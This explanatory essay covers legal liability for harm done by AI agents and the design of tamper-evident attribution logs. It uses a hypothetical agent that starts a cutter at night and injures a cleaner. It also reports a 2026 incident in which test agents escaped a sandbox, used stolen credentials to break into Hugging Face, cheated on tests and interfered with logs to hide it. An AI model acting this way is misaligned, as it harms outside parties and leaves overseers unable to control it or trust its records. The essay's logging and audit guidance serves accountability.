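Suppose the joinery opens a workshop in Dublin in January 2027 and buys a newly released commercial agent to run its computer-controlled cutter. Dana tells the agent to "keep the cutting list moving". At 03:10 one night a timer activates the agent, which finds a backlog and starts the cutter. Marta, who works for an outside cleaning firm, is wiping down the cutting bed and loses the tip of a finger. Nobody had told the agent whether to cut at night.

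Marta can try several legal routes, and the question of who initiated the cut matters far more on some of them than on others.

### Negligence by the deployer

To win a negligence claim, Marta has to prove that the joinery owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable business would, and that this caused her injury. The joinery can be liable even though it didn't choose to start the cutter. It gave an agent control of a dangerous machine, left a timer running overnight and fitted nothing to stop the blade when somebody was in the way.

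The model's initiative matters here only because it affects what the joinery could have foreseen. Courts generally look at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so it may not help the joinery to argue that nobody expects an agent to start cutting wood at 03:10. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares an AI model to a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner didn't intend what the tiger did, but knew it could happen. Nelson isn't sure that AI models are really like tigers. The comparison also fits an agent that runs a cutting machine better than one that sends a rude email.

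Companies often blame such incidents on a "misconfiguration". Anna Collard of KnowBe4 argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that this explanation may help the claimant. If an agent had more access than its job required, an investigator will want to know why. KnowBe4 sells security products, but Collard's argument is sound, because someone chose the setting or failed to check it.

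Negligence law has two large gaps. Many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss, so the rental firms that lost bookings along with PocketOS's database might struggle to sue a developer with which they had no contract. Marta also has to identify a specific failure, so she might lose if the joinery had taken every sensible precaution and the agent had still found a way to start the cutter.

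### Treating the agent like an employee

If a night-shift worker had carelessly started the machine, Marta wouldn't need to find any fault in how the joinery was run. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This applies even if the employee acted on their own initiative or against orders, as long as the act was closely enough connected with the job.

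If this rule applied to agents, the joinery would be liable, because running the cutter was the agent's job. The delegated scope would also matter less, because an employer usually can't escape liability by pointing to a private instruction that the worker ignored.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, but software can't commit a wrong because it owes nobody a duty of care. To apply it to an agent, a court would have to extend the law and compare the agent with a careful worker, who would have looked at the cutting bed first. That comparison seems workable for a cutter, but it is harder for tasks that no person could do, such as reading 10,000 messages in a minute.

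Another objection is that holding the joinery liable is unfair. Employers choose, train and discipline their staff, but a joinery can't retrain a model, so it would be paying for behaviour that came from the model developer. The usual reply is that whoever profits from the work should bear its risks and insure against them. This reply is more convincing for a large company than for a small one, and it is also a reason to let Marta sue the developers.

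### California's rule on the autonomy defence

In any civil claim, the defendant may argue that the AI acted by itself. California has prohibited that argument since 1 January 2026, under the bill AB 316. The State Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It defines AI as a machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include the joinery's agent.

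Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. An earlier version of the bill didn't state this, and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature clarified this in amendments of 2 September 2025.

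If Marta's accident had happened in California, the joinery couldn't have denied liability on the grounds that the agent decided to start the cutter. It could still have argued that no reasonable business would have expected an agent to do that. This argument also depends on the model's choice, but it requires evidence about what people knew as well. So who initiated the act is still relevant in California, but it can't settle the case alone.

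The change is modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The word "used" also covers small deployers, so the joinery, like OpenAI, could not blame the model, though it could try to show that a developer was partly at fault.

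### The EU's revised product liability rules

In product liability, Marta has to prove that a product was defective, but not that anybody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to a product first sold on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.

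**Software and its makers.** Software counts as a product. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains in the directive's recitals that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Marta could sue the company that sold the agent. If the defect lay in the model, and the seller had built that model into its product, she could also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. Each can be liable for the whole amount, and they can then argue between themselves over who should pay.

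Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Volunteers who give away a scaffold could therefore avoid liability, but a company that builds the same scaffold into a commercial product would be liable for its defects. The joinery in this example is only a customer, but it could count as a manufacturer if it built its own agent or substantially modified the one it bought.

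**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable uses, other products it is likely to work with, and any ability to learn or gain new features after sale. According to the recitals, manufacturers who build a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" are still liable for any harm it causes. Under this rule, they can't avoid liability because the model acted on its own initiative, and that initiative may be evidence of the defect. Listing every imaginable risk in the manual doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

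Marta still has to persuade the court about what people are entitled to expect. She could argue that an agent sold for controlling machinery should check that nobody is near the blade. Rerunning the agent many times would help to show whether it often skips that check or did so only once. The seller might reply that the cutter's own safety guard should have stopped the blade, and if that is right, she may have sued the wrong manufacturer.

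**Defences.** Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. This defence isn't available if the defect came from software or updates within their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. They also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. A developer would find it hard to use this second defence for overstepping in general, since AuthorizationBench and other studies have measured it, but might succeed with a new kind of behaviour.

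An outsider's contribution to the harm, such as a malicious instruction hidden in an email, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, though that person's own carelessness can. Contract terms can't limit a claim under the directive, so the liability cap in Anthropic's terms wouldn't apply to such a claim.

**Damage.** Only people can claim under the directive, and only for some losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of data that isn't for professional use. Marta qualifies easily, but PocketOS wouldn't, because it is a company and its database was for business. The joinery couldn't recover its £85 for express delivery, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The directive is therefore of little use for most of the harm agents have done so far.

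**Evidence.** Marta has no access to the agent's logs. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data. If it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

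The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the recitals, this includes missing logs where the law requires them. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and Marta shows that her claim is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

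These rules cover only evidence held by the two sides. If Marta sues the agent's seller and not the joinery, national rules decide whether she can obtain Dana's instruction and the timer settings. Some of the evidence may also be gone by the time she sues. She has three years from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable, but OpenClaw keeps its run history for only seven days by default.

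EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive, and Marta would sue under Irish law, not the directive itself. Her lawyer should check whether the Irish legislation is in force and whether it keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, which countries may remove for some products. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

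### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident injured nobody, but it dominated the American debate that year. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Tucker adds that they used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed to complete a task.

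*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

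OpenAI started the runs, and the agents chose the target. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI asked for or approved the intrusion, which the company called "unexpected" and "unprecedented". In Anthropic's test incidents, a misconfiguration had left a connection to the internet open, but here the agents made their own way out. That made them harder to contain, which perhaps makes OpenAI's failure to do so more forgivable. But OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so it could have foreseen that they might try to hack something.

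On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It is asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If AB 316 applies, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. But AB 316 concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents didn't break into LASST's systems, so OpenAI could argue that AB 316 doesn't apply. Even if it does, LASST would still have to prove any knowledge or intent that the computer-access law requires.

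### Consumer protection and Ferguson's argument

American regulators can also use Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break this law without meaning any harm. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A promise about safety can be deceptive if the company doesn't keep it. The regulator examines what the company did or said, so it matters little whether a person or a model chose the final act.

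Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, consumer data and agents that got out of their sandboxes. The article calls the investigation confirmed, but the Reuters story it relies on attributes the news to the New York Post, so some caution is sensible.

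At a Reuters event on 25 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to talking about agents as though they were people, saying it helps companies avoid liability for results they caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He also said "audit trails tell the real story" and argued that regulators should apply existing law before asking for new powers.

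Ferguson is right that a company can't hand its legal duties to software. But the comparison with an obedient tool fits the Hugging Face case badly, because nobody seems to have told the agents to go there. An audit trail might confirm this, which would help OpenAI if liability depended on who ordered the intrusion but hurt it if liability depended on whether anyone was monitoring the agents. The trail may also be unreliable if the agents could alter it, and Painter testified that they had tried.

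Zweifel-Keegan concludes that Ferguson's remark creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Keeping such logs is a good idea, but Zweifel-Keegan reads too much into a remark at an event, which isn't a rule and doesn't bind a court.

Ferguson's position is less of a reversal than it may seem. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because the deception would come from the tool's customers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running its own agents, so no customer was involved.

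Consumer law is a less clear fit for an internal test. MLex (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, while some observers think consumer protection is a poor match for experiments on products that nobody has bought. Regulators would have a stronger case if they could show that Hugging Face's own users were harmed, or that OpenAI broke public promises about containing its agents.

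### The missing intent in criminal law

Who initiated an action matters most in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, requires that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A person who orders an agent to break into a company's computers can be guilty just as if they had used any other program. The statute is harder to apply when the model itself chose to break in.

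At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident would make it read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Replacing an employee with an agent makes such a difference because a company has no mind of its own. American courts treat an employee's intent as the company's when the employee commits a crime in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. An employee who broke into Hugging Face to finish a task could supply that intent, but an agent can't under current law, so if an agent did the same thing, nobody might be guilty of a crime.

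Several former Justice Department officials doubt that a prosecution would work. Leonard Bailey, who led its cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Kiran Raj, another former official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, that intent will be hard to attribute to the company.

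Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents another incident would at least be "knowing". His argument is strong for negligence or recklessness but weaker under the CFAA, because knowing that an agent might break in somewhere differs from knowing that it is now breaking into Hugging Face. The CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access.

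However, a company can learn of an incident while it is still happening. An op-ed from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If staff had seen an alert on the first day and left the agents running, prosecutors would have a person who knew what was happening. No such evidence is public, but alert times and staff messages could matter more than anything the model wrote.

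Liability might depend on whether the developer intended the intrusion. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many machines. He was convicted under the CFAA even though he hadn't meant to do that damage. But he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to contain its agents.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a related point in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser has an agent that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and a lower court had temporarily blocked Perplexity's tools from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. According to Techdirt, it ruled that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

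It is hard to decide which person is responsible. When a user asks an agent to buy toilet paper from Amazon, the purchase can be traced to someone who chose the errand and the website. The Hugging Face break-in can be traced only to people who started a test, without choosing the target or deciding to break in. Under the ruling, the agent can't be treated as the person who gained access, but the ruling doesn't identify a human who intended to gain it.

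### Proposals for filling the gap

Ohm thinks existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may cover some incidents, but he expects years of confusing case law. He urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault or intent, where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up a similar idea as "if you break it, you pay for it."

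Where strict liability applies, it wouldn't matter who initiated the act. Marta would only have to prove that the agent injured her. Strict liability would also encourage companies to invest in precautions that a court might not think to require under negligence law. But Ohm's version probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody, unless the company counts as critical infrastructure. A broader version could discourage tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, since those tests may also trigger it. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the joinery or a developer pays.

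Another proposal is to change the hacking law. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that the law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. In *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Mills (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts such a change would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

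A bill of this kind would also have to specify what the operator must have known. If it required no knowledge, the joinery could be guilty of a crime because of a model's unforeseeable choice. Recklessness seems a better standard, because it would cover a company that ignored repeated warnings but not one that took reasonable care. Prosecutors would still have to show what people at the company knew before the agent acted.

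Lawmakers could instead recognise the AI as a legal person and make it the defendant. The California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that this might let the people and companies that profited from an AI avoid liability for it. An agent also has no money to pay Marta, and it is hard to see what punishing it would achieve.

By December 2026, members of Congress disagreed partly about whether new rules were needed. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats wanted new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

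### Routes and the records that decide them

| Route | Defendant | What the other side has to prove | Record most likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Usually the deployer, sometimes a developer | Carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Access settings, earlier incidents and warnings |
| Vicarious liability, if courts extend it to agents | The deployer | The act would have been a wrong if an employee had done it, and was closely connected with the agent's job | The task the deployer set, and the action trace |
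| Product liability under the EU directive | The manufacturer of the agent or of a defective component | A defect, a type of damage the directive covers, and a link between them; courts may presume the defect or the link | Software version, default prompts, test results and run logs |
| American consumer protection | The company, in a case brought by the FTC or a state | An unfair or deceptive practice, whatever the company intended | Public safety claims, set against internal tests and logs |
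| Criminal law under the CFAA | A person or a company | Intentional access without authorisation | Instructions, alerts and staff messages that show who knew what, and when |

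## Designing records that show what started each action

Every legal route open to Marta depends on records that somebody has to set up before the accident, because nobody can add the information later if the software never saved it. An ordinary activity log may show that an agent placed an order at 06:02, but not whether a person, a timer or a stranger's email triggered the order.

### The fields of one record

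Suppose the joinery keeps full records for its drawer-runner job. On Monday 30 November 2026 the agent orders 100 runners as usual, and the scaffold saves this record:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for this order |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | What happened outside the joinery? | 06:02, order for 100 runners at £2 each, supplier's reference 58213 |
| Trigger type | What caused the scaffold to call the model? | Scheduled job, due at 06:00 |
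| Author of the triggering text | Who wrote the words that opened the run? | Dana: "Top up the drawer runners from the stock sheet" |
| Creator and version of the schedule | Who set it up, and who last changed it? | Dana, 24 November 2025; Aisha made version 3 on 9 March 2026, moving the start from 07:00 to 06:00 |
| Standing instruction in force | What else had somebody told the model? | Workspace instructions, version 5, by Aisha: "Use standard delivery unless Dana says otherwise" |
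| Model and scaffold versions | Which software made the choice and carried it out? | Example Model 4.1, build of 2 October 2026; OpenClaw 2026.9.3 |
| Parent action | Which earlier step led to this one? | Record 6: the main agent read "100" in the stock sheet and passed the order to a subagent |
| Planner | Which agent chose the action? | Main agent |
| Executor | Which agent called the tool? | Ordering subagent |
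| Tool | What did it use, and with what details? | Supplier's order form: item code, quantity 100, standard delivery |
| Scope relied on | Which permission covered the action? | Dana's written limit of 14 September 2026: up to 150 runners a week |
| Approver | Who approved this particular action? | Nobody; the limit didn't require it |

Each record needs separate fields for what triggered the action and who wrote the text the agent received, because a timer can deliver text written by anyone. A single "requested by" field would often contain the wrong name.

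The approver field should contain "nobody" when nobody approved the action. If it is blank, an investigator can't tell whether nobody approved the action or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem with whole phases of a run, such as a retry or a handover. They suggest the software could mark the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved.

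Nian and colleagues prove, with what they acknowledge is a simple argument, that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if the joinery requires Tom's approval for orders above £500 but its log has no approver field, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has.

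The scaffold should fill in the fields, because a model's statement that it had permission doesn't prove that it did. If no written permission matches an action, the scaffold should enter "none found" and leave a person to decide whether the action was authorized. It should also save the text of each instruction, or a link to an archived copy of that exact version, since Dana may later rewrite the file. Blocked actions should be recorded too, so that reviewers can recognize repeated attempts.

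### Three published designs

A tuple is an ordered list of items. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes attaching one to every action in an agent's log. (The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints.) It has six items:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain of people and agents behind the action, starting with the person who authorised it. The planner, executor and tool have the same meanings as in the joinery's record. Auth is the authority that every person and agent in the chain shares at that moment, and C lists the rules the software checked and the results.

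The tuple has no field for a trigger or a schedule. For the runner order, P would contain Dana, the main agent and the subagent, and it would contain the same three if Dana had typed the request that morning. Besanson's log also stores the state of the system before each action, so a developer could put the trigger there, but the design doesn't require it. Anyone who uses the tuple for an agent that runs on timers should add both fields.

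The design handles subagents better. Besanson arranges the log as a tree, with each subagent's full records attached to the action that started that subagent. This structure is meant to prevent "attribution dilution", where every action has a named agent but the link to the original person becomes hard to follow after several handovers.

Besanson also wrote a program that compares a finished log with the declared rules, without access to the model or its prompts. It found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each. Besanson wrote the rules, the simulation and the checking program, so the result mainly shows that they agree with one another and is weak evidence about real agents. A more informative test would be to damage some of the records and check whether the program detects the damage.

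Nian and colleagues provide two measures of how well a log identifies who was behind an agent's actions. Both count links backwards from the tool or agent that carried out the action, and stop at the first link that is missing:

attribution completeness = actions with the whole chain recovered ÷ all relevant actions

attribution chain depth = total links recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Besanson uses "attribution completeness" for a much weaker requirement. The chain must contain at least one person or agent, and its members must share some authority. A record that named only the ordering subagent could pass Besanson's test, but it would fail Nian and colleagues' because it doesn't lead back to Dana.

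Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program some of them helped build, as evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Aegis sits between the model and its tools, checks each tool call against a set of rules, and saves the call's details and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

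Aegis records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it. Its results show that speed is a poor reason to keep no records, but not that recording the origin of an action is equally easy. Nian and colleagues haven't yet used their measures to audit a deployed system from start to finish.

In their May 2026 agenda, Hu and colleagues also want people to be able to use records to measure each party's contribution, trace it through the run, and step in before the harm becomes irreversible. Hu and colleagues tie responsibility to what a party could have foreseen, so the records also have to cover what each party knew and when. For the joinery, this means keeping release notes, warnings and reports of earlier errors alongside the log.

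They then give each party a score between 0 and 1 for a given harm on each of several dimensions, such as law, ethics and professional practice. They call the full set of scores a responsibility tensor. A party's overall share is a weighted sum:

share = Σ (weight of dimension × score on that dimension)

The people governing the deployment choose the weights, which add up to one. The formula makes those choices visible, but its result is no more objective than its scores and weights.

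Hu and colleagues' experiments test a smaller part of the agenda. They trained monitors to read the beginning of an agent's run and predict whether it would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. On one, where agents carry out tasks on websites, a monitor associated poorly targeted searches with a 51% risk of failure. This warning came, on average, a quarter of the way through the run. Hu and colleagues attribute such searches to the developer of the agent's add-on skill, who hadn't specified where the agent should search. The monitor doesn't show this, because it predicts failure without identifying who caused it.

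### Auditing 50 actions

A deployer can measure attribution completeness without special software. At the joinery, Aisha could organise an audit like this:

1. List the agent's outward-facing actions over three months from the mail server, the bank and suppliers' accounts. The agent's own log can't reveal actions that it failed to record.
2. Choose 50 at random.
3. Give the records to someone outside the team, such as the joinery's accountant, and let nobody on the team help.
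4. Ask that person to name the trigger, the author and date of the text behind the action, and the permission that covered it, with a record to support each answer. A plausible guess counts as a failure.
5. Have a second person check the answers. A few test actions that Aisha set up herself will show whether the accountant can arrive at a convincing but wrong chain.

Suppose the accountant reconstructs 41 of the 50 chains, for an attribution completeness of 82%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between about 69% and 90%, so a rise to 86% at the next audit wouldn't prove that anything had improved.

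The average can also hide poor results on the actions that matter most. If somebody typed a request for 30 of the 50 actions, and the accountant reconstructed all 30, the success rate for the other 20, whose origins are hardest to remember, was only 55% (11 of 20).

The next step is to sort the nine failures by cause. Suppose every full chain has four links, running from the tool to the agent, then to the job or file that prompted it, and finally to a person:

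| Cause of failure | Actions | Links recovered for each |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a person's login | 3 | 1 |
| A summary had replaced the original instruction | 2 | 3 |
| The agent followed a memory file with no edit history | 2 | 2 |
| Entries were missing from a log that the agent could change | 1 | 1 |
| The run used two model providers, and half of it was missing | 1 | 2 |

The 41 complete chains contribute 164 links and the nine failures contribute 16, so the chain depth is 180/50, or 3.6 out of 4. That is 90% of the maximum, although only 82% of the chains are complete, so depth shouldn't be reported alone. If every chain in the sample had lost only its last link, the depth would still be 3 out of 4, but no action could be traced to a person.

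Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough, because that depends on the risks of the deployment. The table of causes is more useful than the score. Giving the agent its own login would have fixed three of the nine failures and raised completeness to 88%.

### The usual causes of failure

**Agents under a person's name.** When an agent sends mail through Dana's account, the mail server records Dana as the sender. If the agent sends a rude email, she can't prove that she didn't write it, and she could also blame the agent for one she did write. The agent needs its own account, even if customers see the joinery's usual address. That account should be linked to whoever allowed the agent to act. Delegation tokens are meant to provide this link.

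When the scaffold summarises a long conversation, as Summer Yue thinks hers did, the log should keep both the original and the summary. Reports from subagents can lose information too. Besanson warns that if the main agent's log reduces a subagent's work to a line such as "the agent decided X", nobody can tell whether the subagent was following an instruction or made the decision itself.

An agent may act on a note that it wrote and revised in earlier sessions. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's code, they found an add-on skill with instructions for the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that affects its behaviour in later sessions. An attacker could use the same method to leave a lasting instruction, and a log of tool calls might show only that the agent had edited a file. The scaffold should save every version of such files and record which run produced it. Ordinary version-control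 software can do this.

Agents often have permission to edit any file on the computer they run on, including their own log. Painter's testimony about OpenAI's agents suggests that the risk of an agent changing its log is real. The scaffold should immediately send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent alter old ones.

Some agents switch between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun did. Each company then has records of only part of the run, filed under its own reference numbers and kept for its own retention period. The deployer can avoid most of this trouble by giving every run one identifier and saving its own copy of every request and reply. This is harder when part of the run belongs to another business. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

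One fallback for text whose logs have disappeared is to hide a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, this method correctly attributed between 82% and 87% of the text. In a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, although other methods scored 4.2% at most. Someone has to install it before the agents write anything, and even a perfect result would show only which agent wrote a message, not what prompted the agent to write it.

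### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

Suppose the stock sheet shows "100.00" and the model orders 10,000 runners, as in the earlier example. Entry 5 records what the sheet showed and has the (invented) fingerprint 7c9. Entry 6 records the order, and its fingerprint, e05, depends on both the text of the order and 7c9.

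Later, somebody who wants to blame the sheet changes entry 5 to read "10,000". Anyone who recalculates the entry's fingerprint now gets 3b2, which doesn't match the stored 7c9. If the person who made the edit also replaces 7c9 with 3b2, entry 6 no longer matches e05. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 5 to the end of the log.

Somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so a chain stored only on the agent's own computer offers little protection. Sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an accountant, every evening solves most of the problem. If the accountant has Monday's fingerprint, nobody can rewrite Monday's entries without producing a different one. The accountant's copy also shows whether somebody has cut entries off the end, which the remaining chain wouldn't reveal.

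Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries but doesn't link them cryptographically.
- Level 2 adds a hash chain.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

The agent mustn't have access to the signing key, or it could sign a false log. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because somebody may have changed it before it was signed. None of these levels ensures that an entry was correct when it was written, so if the scaffold records the wrong author, the chain will preserve the mistake.

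### What even a complete log leaves out

A complete record of the hinge order would include Dana's sentence, the job, the scratch note, the dispatch notice and every word the model produced. An investigator could use it to establish that the model planned to buy express delivery and later did so, but not why it chose this over asking Dana.

Saving the model's written reasoning helps, but it may not describe what caused the next step, as Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents showed. Reruns are better evidence, and they are the main reason to record the exact model version, its settings and the full text it received, as well as the tool call. But the model's provider may retire that version, and a newer one could behave differently. If the reason for an action is likely to matter, the deployer should arrange the reruns within weeks rather than wait for a court case.

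### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in certain products covered by laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The joinery's drawer-runner agent almost certainly isn't one of them, but an agent that sorted the joinery's job applications might be.

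According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, which reproduces the amended text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. (In the Act, the provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.)

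Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention triggers, schedules or who wrote the instructions. A provider could perhaps argue that its logs comply even if they don't show who started an action, although many of an agent's risks would be hard to identify without that information.

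*Article 19*, on activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), also on activeMind.legal, places the same duty on deployers. Both allow exceptions under other laws, especially data protection law. Six months is much longer than OpenClaw's default but much shorter than the time Marta has to bring a product liability claim.

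None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging and retention duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. This could matter for agents, since their developers update them constantly, and people may disagree about whether swapping in a new model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

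Under the amendments, the European Commission must also specify by August 2027 where it will limit particular duties, potentially including those in Articles 12 and 19, because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. Machinery moves to a separate regime, in which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect a list of articles that includes Articles 12 and 19 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

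Because of the delay, the AI Act's logging duties don't yet apply to the agent when Marta has her accident in January 2027, whatever the agent's classification. If the agent's logs were missing, she couldn't rely on the Act to have a court presume a defect.

### The privacy cost

The records that explain an agent's actions also contain a lot of personal information. The joinery's records would include customers' addresses, suppliers' emails, and everything Dana types to the agent and when she types it. A manager could use them to monitor her, and a thief would get several years of correspondence in one place.

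Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, removing personal details and restricting access, but they haven't established which of these leaves enough evidence for an audit.

A reasonable compromise is to store each record in two parts. The first contains the trigger, the authors, the versions, the permission, the links between actions and a fingerprint of any longer text. This part reveals fairly little, so the joinery could keep it for several years. The second contains the full emails and documents, which the joinery would lock away and delete sooner.

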